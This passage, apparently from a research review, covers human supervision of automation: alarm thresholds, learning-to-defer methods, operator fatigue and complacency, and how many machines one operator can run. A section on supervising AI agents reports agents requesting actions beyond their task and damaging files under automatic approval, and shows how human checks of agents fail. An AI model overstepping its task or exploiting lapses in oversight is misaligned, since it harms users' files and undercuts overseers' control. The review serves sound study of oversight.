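The sensitive setting is better when the alarm acts alone or when the person has time to check every alarm. But it produces 166 alarms per 1,000 events, and a person with time for only 60 has to ignore nearly two-thirds of them, including most of the real faults. The strict setting produces about 56 alarms, so the person can check them all. The calculation assumes that the person picks alarms at random. Someone who could tell which alarms were most urgent would do better, so an alarm that ranks events may be more useful than one that is only on or off.

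The analysis is theoretical, and the size of the effect in a real control room would depend on how its operators behave. But the analysis means that a manufacturer cannot choose the best threshold without knowing who will answer the alarm, and that a company that cuts its crew should reconsider its existing thresholds.

### Software that learns when to ask a person

The expected-value rule assigns a whole category of events to either the human or the automation. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods that choose separately for each event. The simplest, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, passes an event to a person whenever the software's confidence falls below a threshold, even if the person would do worse. Since 2018, researchers have worked on "learning to defer", in which the software also estimates how likely the person is to be right.

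If all mistakes are equally bad, the software should defer to the person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. For example, software that is 70 percent likely to be right should keep a case if the person's chance is 65 percent, but software that is 90 percent likely to be right should pass the case on if the person's chance is 95 percent. This rule applies the earlier expected-value comparison to one case at a time.

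Some mistakes do more harm than others, and people have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that accounts for both. It was tested on a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. One program flagged suspicious applications. A second program and nine simulated analysts, each able to handle a limited number of cases, then decided which to reject. The method predicted how likely each analyst was to be right about each case and looked for the assignment that would lead to the least total harm from mistakes.

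On average, the method reduced losses from mistakes by 8.4 percent. In one scenario, accepting a fraud counted as a loss of 1 and rejecting an honest customer as a loss of 0.057. The average loss per 100 flagged applications was 3.4 with the method, 4.0 with random assignment, 4.6 with the program alone and 4.8 if the bank rejected every flagged application.

In one of the six scenarios the researchers tried, the method did no better than random assignment. In that scenario, false alarms carried the lowest penalty, and the predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The method can therefore fail when it predicts people's performance poorly. The researchers also fixed the program's share at about a tenth of the cases, so the test shows how to distribute work within a team but gives little guidance on how many cases the program should keep.

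Some methods train the software to specialise in the cases it will decide itself, without penalising its mistakes on the cases it will pass to people. This can improve results as long as the people are available. But if an analyst is ill or busy, the software has to decide cases it never learned to handle. To avoid this problem, which matters for small crews, Alves and colleagues trained their program on all the cases.

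### When the person is busy or tired

Each case that software passes to a person also delays the cases behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a language model whose doubtful answers go into a queue for expert review. The system should defer only if

(1 − chance that the answer is right) × cost of a wrong answer > marginal cost of deferring

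The marginal cost of deferring a case includes the expert's time and the extra waiting the case causes. This cost rises as the queue grows, so a system with a long queue should keep answers that it would have passed to the expert when the queue was empty. With the costs Saketos and colleagues used in their experiments, the system should never defer an answer with more than about a 69 percent chance of being right, even if the expert is idle.

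The system also has to learn how far to trust the model's confidence, but it gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If a few early reviews make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops requesting reviews and never gets the feedback needed to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. It therefore defers to experts more at first and less as evidence accumulates.

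They tested this approach by simulation, using small language models' answers to mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers measured their confidence. On the mathematics problems this measure was informative, and a policy that trusted it did fairly well. On the medical questions it was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers matched, the two main models were right only 79 and 68 percent of the time, and the policy that trusted the measure had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of newer systems, but any system that checks only its doubtful answers could miss errors it is confident about. The study also assumes that the experts are always right.

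Experts make more mistakes at some times than at others. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they wrongly flagged, which is the false-alarm rate in the expected-value rule, rose from about 17 percent in the early morning to 28 percent in the late morning.

Two recent methods try to allow for such changes. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) is based on the assumption that a person's accuracy first improves with practice and then declines as cases accumulate. The software counts the cases it has sent to the person and plans ahead to avoid using up the person's best period on easy ones. It also keeps the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. On four sets of images, it was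 generally more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, whatever share of the cases the software kept. But the people were simulated, with fatigue that followed the pattern the method assumes and no recovery until the next session. This gave the method an advantage that it might not have with real operators.

The method of Mou and colleagues learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, without assuming a particular pattern, and adjusts when recent answers turn out to be right or wrong. In a test of naming the object in a picture, it improved the combined accuracy of the human and software by about 1 to 3 percentage points over a method that ignored time. The people in this test were simulated, using the accuracy curves of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, although with 200 answers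 from each annotator the smallest gain could have been chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts, but for the X-rays the researchers had exaggerated the change in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

Most of the improvement in the picture test came from knowing the usual pattern. When the person behaved as expected, withholding all feedback about their answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback was more useful when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. This suggests an employer who knows operators do worse at the end of a night shift could get much of the benefit from a fixed timetable, without monitoring individuals.

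Mou and colleagues also point out that software that has stopped sending cases to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Saketos and colleagues found a similar problem with learning about the software, because only human reviews reveal its mistakes. Both problems get worse as a crew shrinks, since there are fewer reviews and each person sees fewer cases. One remedy is to send people some cases at random. Alves and colleagues suggest this to keep performance reviews fair, because otherwise the best analysts may get the hardest cases and appear to get worse.

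Much of the field still does not address these problems. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability from its analysis. Its experiments also use pictures, documents and exam questions, where a wrong answer does not affect the next case, whereas an operator's wrong response to a failing pump may well affect what happens next.

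Choosing between the person and the software can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a program that analyses vital signs and a doctor who can ask about the patient's medical history. If each has information that the other lacks, a prediction that uses both can be better than a perfect choice between them. Asking takes the doctor's time, so the program should ask only when the answer is likely to help enough. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the condition for deferring to an expert is that doing so is expected to reduce loss by more than the expert's fee. During the ammonia alarm, combining the software's readings with the crew's air measurements was more useful than choosing between them.

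### Fixed rules or flexible ones

A fixed rule has practical advantages over one that changes from case to case. Operators know in advance which problems are theirs and can train for them. Investigators can check whether everyone followed the rule. To write the rule, designers must state how serious they think a miss and a false alarm would be, which they might otherwise never discuss. And because the choice is made in advance, nobody has to estimate probabilities during an emergency, when there may be no time and people are likely to estimate them badly.

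The main argument against fixed rules is that the inputs change. The operator may be fresh or tired, the queue may be empty or full, and a person's error rate depends on what the automation has been doing. Sheridan and Nadler describe an ATR-72 airliner that met icing near Chicago in 1994. The autopilot countered a tendency to turn right until it reached its limit, then disengaged as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover. A miss rate measured on pilots who had been flying by hand would not have applied to this crew.

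Leaving the automation in charge can be just as bad. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power near California, and the autopilot tried to counter the resulting roll while the pilot looked for the cause. The autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft dropped, and the pilot regained control by hand at 9,500 feet. A blanket rule, whether to trust the automation or to take over from it, would still allow some accidents of this kind.

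Flexible methods respond to changing conditions, but they also have risks. Mou and colleagues warn that software that rates a person as unreliable will take over more cases, reducing human oversight just when the software may be wrong. They want experts to be able to override it. They also warn that employers could use the records of each person's accuracy to monitor workers. In an emergency, an operator who isn't sure whether the software is handling a problem may lose time finding out.

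A rule can also use criteria other than expected loss, some of which Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss. Expected loss treats one disaster with a loss of 1,000 as equal to 100 nuisances with a loss of 10 each, and many people would reject that trade if the disaster killed someone. One common alternative is to limit one kind of mistake and then minimise the other. The rule supplied with the bank-fraud data, for example, was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than 5 percent of honest applicants. For a spacecraft, the limit would more naturally apply to misses. In the worked example, a 10 percent limit on misses would rule out the human at any value of p, without anyone having to assign a loss value to a death.

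Bainbridge points out that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response, which favours a fixed rule for them. For slower anomalies, designers can let the allocation vary with the operator's workload, as long as the operator can always see whether a person or the automation is handling the problem. The evidence for varying it is still modest, mostly small gains with simulated people. Designers need to recalculate even a fixed rule whenever the crew, the software or the fault rate changes, because any of these changes can reverse the answer, as the worked example shows.

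## Measuring how much attention an operator can spare

The earlier example assumed that a busy operator reaches 70 percent of events in time. To find the real figure, a designer has to measure how much attention the operator can spare for faults. This is difficult because most operators also watch sensors and plan what the machines will do next, and these tasks compete for their attention.

### What suffers when tasks compete

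Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, studied this competition with 36 student pilots at the University of Illinois. The team's journal article, *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, followed in 2005. Each pilot flew one mission with one simulated drone and another with two. Each mission had ten legs of 5 to 8 minutes. On each leg, the pilot flew to a set of coordinates, looked for a camouflaged bunker on the way, and answered a question about what was at the destination. The pilot also watched four gauges for any that drifted into a red zone. A failed gauge reset itself after about 30 seconds.

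Twelve pilots did all of this without automated help. Another twelve heard an alarm when a gauge failed and had their instructions read aloud. An autopilot steered for the remaining twelve. Each cell in the table gives the result with one drone, then with two.

| | By hand and eye | Spoken instructions and alarms | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures detected | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
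| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Hidden bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |

With the second drone, the pilots steered no less accurately and reported on their assigned destinations about as well as before. But they missed more bunkers and monitored the gauges less well, even though the researchers had told them to give every task equal priority. An overloaded operator may therefore miss more faults without doing worse at the work that managers measure. With so few pilots and failures, the drop from 85 to 73 percent could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the pilots detected failures more slowly and missed more bunkers.

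The autopilot helped pilots find bunkers partly by keeping the drone on a course that passed over them and partly by freeing their attention. Of the bunkers that appeared on screen, pilots steering two drones by hand found 52 percent, and those with the autopilot found 79 percent. However, only the audible alarm, not the autopilot, helped pilots notice gauge failures sooner. Automating one task does not guarantee that operators will use the time saved to watch for faults.

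Psychologists disagree about why tasks interfere with each other. According to strict single-channel theory, people do one thing at a time, so the times for each task add up. In single-resource theory, tasks can overlap until they exhaust a common pool of mental effort. In multiple-resource theory, there are several pools, such as one for seeing and another for hearing, which would explain why it is easier to drive while listening to the news than while reading it.

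Wickens and colleagues tested all three. If people did one thing at a time, a task that arrived a second earlier, while the pilot was still busy, would have to wait a second longer, but the data showed no such pattern. To test for a single pool, they scored each task for difficulty and added up the scores. The totals correlated strongly with the share of bunkers found (0.93) but only weakly with the time taken to notice gauge failures (0.18), because one total cannot reflect the advantage of hearing an alarm. With only six combinations of conditions to compare, the high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a designer who adds up the difficulty of an operator's tasks without considering which senses they use will probably misjudge the load.

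Operators can also fixate on one display. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, pilots who were inspecting a target responded slowly to audible alarms. This effect nearly disappeared in the 2003 experiment, which offered small cash prizes for good performance, and the researchers concluded that such tunnelling is partly a choice. The prizes may not explain the difference, because these were separate experiments, and behaviour with a ten-dollar prize at stake is weak evidence of how a crew behaves in danger. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in 1972. Its crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft slowly descending.

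The percentages in the drone experiment depend on its equipment. The pilots steered by twisting a joystick, typed on a keypad, and had a separate monitor for each drone. A modern operator who clicks on a map would get different numbers. But a control room with newer screens still has to allow for the limits of eyesight. Experiments that Wickens and colleagues review found that people respond more slowly once two displays are more than about 6 or 7 degrees apart, and beyond about 30 degrees they have to turn their heads.

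### What each measure misses

A traditional way to measure spare attention is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses indicate that the main work leaves less attention to spare. Ephrath and Curry used this method in 1977 with 15 professional pilots flying simulated landings. According to Gawron, the time the pilots took to detect failures depended on which controls they were handling themselves as well as on their workload.

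A secondary task also measures only the kind of attention it uses. Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic made people worse at spotting failures in a system they were monitoring, but an extra tracking task did not. When people controlled the system by hand, the tracking task impaired detection instead. An operator might therefore appear to have plenty of attention to spare on a button-and-light task but have no capacity left for diagnosis. In live operations, the extra task also takes up some of the attention it is meant to measure.

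Response time to the faults themselves is a more direct measure, but it exists only for faults that someone noticed. In the drone experiment, the average detection time excluded gauge failures that pilots missed. A crew that misses the hardest faults can therefore appear faster than one that finds them late, so a study needs to report the miss rate along with the response time.

Ratings, body signals and activity logs are easier to collect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected all three from the same 36 participants, who each did six tasks writing short Python programs with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

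Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. A supervisor could use such ratings to notice that one operator is checking less than usual, but not to decide which of two operators checks more.

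The body signals did worse. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and mostly showed people relaxing as the session went on. Across the whole group, participants seemed to make fewer eye fixations per minute on tasks where they caught the defect. But the sixteen people who had both caught and missed a defect made more fixations per minute when they caught one. An alarm that used the group's average to detect inattentive operators could easily go off at the wrong moments.

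Activity logs can also mislead. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so nearly everyone looked diligent. Typing speed and mouse distance did not distinguish participants who caught the defect from those who missed it. But those who caught it spent 62 percent of the time without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Operators who stop typing may therefore be concentrating, even if their company assumes they are idle. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into repairing it.

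The most direct measure in this study was the number of planted defects that people caught, but even that depends on which defects are planted. Participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another, so an examiner could make the same operators look careless or excellent by changing the test.

### Planning while watching

Another common measure is utilisation, the share of time an operator is visibly busy. Cummings, How and colleagues used it in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, an experiment on guiding an automated planner. One person supervised three drones, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles divided the work among themselves by bidding for tasks. The operator identified the targets they found, approved or changed each new plan, and authorised weapons, and could also send vehicles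 to search particular areas. A light and a sound announced a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session.

To see what the human contributed, the researchers compared these operators with one person who approved every plan immediately and never added a search. Operators who guided the planner changed about 30 percent of its plans and found up to 50 percent more targets. They covered up to 30 percent more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but no more than the planner alone when prompts came every 120 seconds. People could judge where a hidden target might be and when an area was worth searching again.

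They did not improve the tracking of known targets, which the planner kept in view 79 to 99 percent of the time, or increase the number of hostile targets destroyed. The researchers concluded that tracking was best left to the machine because it requires quick and exact calculation. For destroying targets, they left the decision to fire to the human and the positioning of the armed drone to the software.

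The 50 percent figure comes from a comparison that used only nine of the experiment's 31 participants, those who responded to the prompts as instructed. They were also the best performers. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The result therefore shows what a cooperative operator can add to a planner, and an average operator would probably add less.

The nine operators were busy for an average of 44 percent of the session, well below the 70 percent at which earlier research found that performance can drop sharply. But the 44 percent excludes monitoring, and the operators needed some of the remaining time to watch the map.

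Faster prompts did not significantly change how busy these nine people were. Across all the participants, however, *The role of human-automation consensus in multiple unmanned vehicle scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and forced new plans of their own in quick succession increased their workload and got worse performance from the vehicles. People with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and did better. A planner that can produce a slightly better plan every few seconds should therefore offer a new one only when the improvement justifies interrupting the operator.

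An operator who has less time per decision also makes more mistakes. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, model this with a standard theory in which a person gathers noisy evidence until time runs out. If the person starts with no leaning either way, the chance of a correct answer after t seconds is

chance correct = Φ(μ√t / σ)

where μ is how fast useful evidence arrives, σ is how noisy it is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that 10 seconds of looking at an image gives an 84 percent chance of being right. Then 20 seconds gives 92 percent and 40 seconds gives 98 percent. Each extra second helps less than the one before, while other images wait and lose value. The researchers therefore propose software that tells the operator how long to spend on each image, allowing less time when more are waiting. An operator's miss rate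 therefore depends partly on how many other things need attention.

### Long watches and reliable machines

Detection also declines over a long watch, as Bainbridge and Cummings noted. According to Gawron's review, the decline is slower when signals are strong, long-lasting and frequent. Stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock also slow it, which suggests that low arousal is part of the problem. A reliable system rarely fails, and many of its faults are faint, so they are close to the hardest kind of signal to detect.

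Operators are much more likely to miss a failure when its signs are faint. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly pushed the aircraft off course. A warning light reduced misses. In a later study of 24 pilots, all responded to a runaway roll within 5 seconds, but they took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes to notice a slow drift in the attitude indicator. These were old cockpits, but a failure that produces no visible change will be hard to notice on any display.

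Operators who have seen a machine work well for a long time check it less often than is safe, a problem researchers call complacency. In a study that Parasuraman and colleagues summarised in 1996, people did a tracking task, managed fuel and dealt with engine malfunctions. They detected 70 percent of the malfunctions when they handled the engines themselves, but less than 40 percent when they only monitored the automation that handled them. Pilots detected less than 60 percent. In another experiment, people detected fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

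In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, that simple practice does not remove it, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. They argued that the two problems overlap because both come from how people distribute attention.

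A model that Wickens and colleagues describe suggests why. People look more often at things that stand out, are easy to look at, change often and matter to their task. They have little reason to look at a machine that rarely fails. Looking less is sensible up to a point, since attention has other uses, but it is hard to say exactly when it becomes complacency. A smaller crew makes the problem worse because each person must divide their attention among more tasks. Telling operators to be more vigilant does not reduce these competing demands.

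The evidence is mixed on whether controlling a system by hand keeps people alert to failures. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people who controlled a simple tracking task by hand detected failures faster and more accurately than people who only monitored it. But in Ephrath and Curry's landing simulator, pilots missed failures only in the part of the flying they were doing by hand. Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's explanation that manual control helps when the feel of the controls gives clues to the failure and the person has enough attention left to use them. Otherwise it is just another task, and landing an aircraft in turbulence leaves little attention for anything else.

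Involving people in the diagnosis may work better than giving them more to control. In an experiment with 30 maritime students, one group entered readings into a program that helped them diagnose a fault, while another group used a program that did the whole diagnosis. Both programs gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. When students later worked without the programs, those who had entered readings solved problems more methodically.

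### Noticing that an aid has become less reliable

Automation can start making more mistakes without any warning, for example because a sensor has worn or conditions have changed. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large a drop in reliability must be before people notice it. Sixty participants each completed twelve scenarios, inspecting phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was right 75 or 90 percent of the time during training. Afterwards its accuracy stayed the same, or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the next 100 results and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

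After 100 results, there was an even chance that a participant had reported a failure if the aid had dropped 2.5 points from a starting level of 75 percent, or 4.6 points from 90 percent. This difference does not necessarily mean that people watch a good aid less carefully. The published model can be used to calculate how often a typical participant would have reported a failure by then, including when nothing had changed.

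| Loss of accuracy | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the weaker aid, people were more ready to report a failure whether or not there was one, but no better at telling the difference. With the stronger aid, each point of lost accuracy raised the chance of a report more steeply. This is statistically expected, because five extra errors are easier to distinguish from chance when the aid is normally more accurate. Among 100 results, chance typically moves the number of errors up or down by about three for an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, and by more than four for one that is right 75 percent of the time.

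Detection was also slow. After 20 results, even a 10-point loss had only about a 14 percent chance of being reported. People differed greatly, so a plan based on the average operator could be badly wrong about the one on duty. For a 5-point loss from 90 percent, the chance of a report in the model is 16 percent for a fairly cautious person and 89 percent for someone equally far from average in the other direction.

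Tan and colleagues counted every participant who had ever pressed the button, so the number of reports could only grow with time, and the analysis cannot show whether vigilance declined. The conditions were also favourable, since participants knew that the aid might get worse and checked every result. An operator who checks one result in ten would see a tenth of the errors. Software is good at counting errors and comparing them with a past rate, provided somebody supplies the correct answers. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent record, so that operators don't have to piece together a trend from scattered mistakes.

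### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face many of the same difficulties. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from Sheridan's framework of supervisory control to study software developers and their coding agents. An agent may write code, change files or use a web browser, and its supervisor reads a record of its actions or approves them one at a time.

People often miss mistakes when they read the record of an agent's actions. In the three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in the steps of an agent that operated a computer. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the interface only by speed and user satisfaction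 would have thought it a success.

In 23 of the 71 cases Dissanayake and colleagues studied, participants made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they ran a test that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what the result meant. Additional general checks would not have helped, because participants needed to think of a specific way the code could be wrong.

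A visible failure made people more careful, but a single success afterward may have made them complacent again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers treat the finding as suggestive.

Operators who approve actions one by one can also let through actions they should refuse. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on an agent's requests as they arose approved 96 of 238 requests (40 percent) to do things beyond its task. Participants who wrote rules for the agent in advance did worse, blocking 25 percentage points less of this overreach among the first 94 participants. Only 16 of the 94 had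 written their own rules, so the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it cannot show how risky automatic approval is in general. It does show that a system designed to require human approval can end up operating without it.

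In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70 percent of software practitioners said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 32 percent said they paid less after an agent had performed reliably. The second figure may be too low, because people do not always notice their attention slipping. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong.

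Running several agents at once divides attention further. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for coordinating coding agents, people used an average of 3.3 agents with the tool and 2.3 without it. They said they would be comfortable supervising 4.0 in the future, up from 2.6. Comfort is a poor guide to how many machines an operator should supervise, given how confident people were about the defects they missed.

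Agents are improving quickly, so error rates from these studies will soon be out of date. The findings about people will probably last longer. Experiments with simulated engines in the 1990s already showed that people detected fewer failures in reliable automation. Better agents may make supervision harder, because their remaining mistakes will be rarer and less obvious.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload had fallen. It recommends that managers count supervision as work and allow time for it. It also proposes letting agents take low-risk actions freely, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Checkpoints would let people undo mistakes they failed to catch. These proposals would save attention for the requests that need it, but the study did not test whether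 they lead to better decisions. It also did not test its hypothesis that people review each request less closely as the number of requests grows.

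## Setting the number of machines per operator

The number of machines one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each machine needs attention and for how long. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. The number of machines one operator can manage at once, called fan-out, is then

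fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, an operator can manage 11 of them, helping one while the other 10 run. *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood on controlling several robots, gives a car as the opposite case. A car has almost no neglect time, the time it can run unattended, so nobody can drive two at once.

The formula leaves the operator no idle time, because eleven machines need 11 minutes of help in every 11 minutes. Keeping the operator below the 70 percent limit on busy time reduces the number to seven machines.

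Interaction time is also easy to underestimate. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Giving the command is the easiest part to time, but in their experience it takes up little of the total. Checking and remembering should take longer as the number of robots grows, so a time measured with one robot will probably be too short for ten. Olsen and Wood therefore also measured fan-out directly, by giving people more simulated robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average.

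### Time spent waiting

A machine that needs help does not always get it at once, because the operator may be helping another machine or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, one minute of waiting cuts the answer from 11 machines to 6.

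To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, an easier one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and a harder one with 13. Three people worked from a table of text and three from a visual timeline. Another three had a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

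Allowing for waiting reduced the calculated fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was 36 percent even when the software fired the weapons. Operators not noticing that a drone needed them accounted for 63 percent of the delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, far more than queueing did.

People who used the software that offered advice became so absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods that they neglected drones that already needed help, and they could not effectively control the four they had. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But Wickens and Dixon saw the same kind of fixation in pilots inspecting a target, and it means a tool meant to raise fan-out can lower it.

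The corrected formula is still a simplification. It counts each minute a machine waits as a minute of the operator's work, although the operator may be helping another machine. Waiting also depends on the number of machines, which is what the designer is trying to calculate, so a waiting time measured with four drones may not hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

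### How long an operator leaves a machine alone

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The results were much too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave short, easy goals to robots they did not trust.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built a new model that separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between ability and belief widens. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate.

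Returning to a robot too early or too late reduces the number of robots an operator can keep working. Suppose again that a robot can run for 10 minutes and needs 1 minute of help. An operator who doesn't trust it and returns after 5 minutes can manage only 6 robots. An operator with 11 robots who returns to each after 20 minutes leaves each one idle for 10 minutes out of every 21, so on average fewer than six are working.

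The evidence comes from simulations. In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) describe one that the group built, in which a player sends robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. When leaving a robot, the player estimates how long it will keep working, and a timer counts down. The robots move at a set speed, so the researchers can calculate how long each could have run. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found that the new model was still more accurate in a less predictable setting. But nobody knows in advance how long a real machine will run before an anomaly stops it.

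If the model is right, doubling the time a machine can run alone will not double the number each operator can manage unless operators also learn to leave each machine alone for longer. They could then leave machines alone for too long, since people readily stop checking reliable ones. A display showing how long each machine could probably run alone might help with both problems, if its estimates were good.

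### One person and a hundred vehicles

The number of robots per operator varies widely in practice. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, cites cases ranging from two or three people operating one robot to one person controlling 12 to 16.

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots in urban search and rescue, proposed a cautious staffing rule that starts with one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, such as a camera, and one more for safety. Designers can then merge or automate roles where this is safe. For 100 vehicles with one camera each, the rule starts with 201 people. Perkins and colleagues cite Murphy and Burke's 2005 work as evidence that operational teams still seldom have more than one robot per person.

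In November 2021, however, one person at a time supervised a swarm of about 100 air and ground vehicles at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The trial was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. A typical command was to search the outside of a building, and the commander did not steer individual vehicles. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. The team had also planned much of each mission in advance, so the commander could start a whole phase with one signal.

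An algorithm estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, mostly from body-worn sensors. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest unbroken overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The commanders still completed their missions.

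These workload figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers had trained the algorithm on a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft, and they took visual workload from a model instead of measuring it, although the job was largely visual. The trial had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system, so it shows what an expert can do but is weak evidence of what an ordinary operator can do. Adams called the work a first step and not "a final solution".

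The commander also had help from people who changed the drones' batteries and walked among them with a device that revived those the exercise had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme, which had five human roles around its swarm, including a "swarm health engineer".

The trial therefore doesn't refute Murphy and Burke, who counted everyone needed to operate robots safely, while the figure of one person per 100 vehicles includes only the commander. The vehicles were small and cheap (about $750 to $3,900 each), and one that stopped during an exercise did little harm. An ambulance drone that stalled, or a robot that stalled next to a trapped person, could do more harm.

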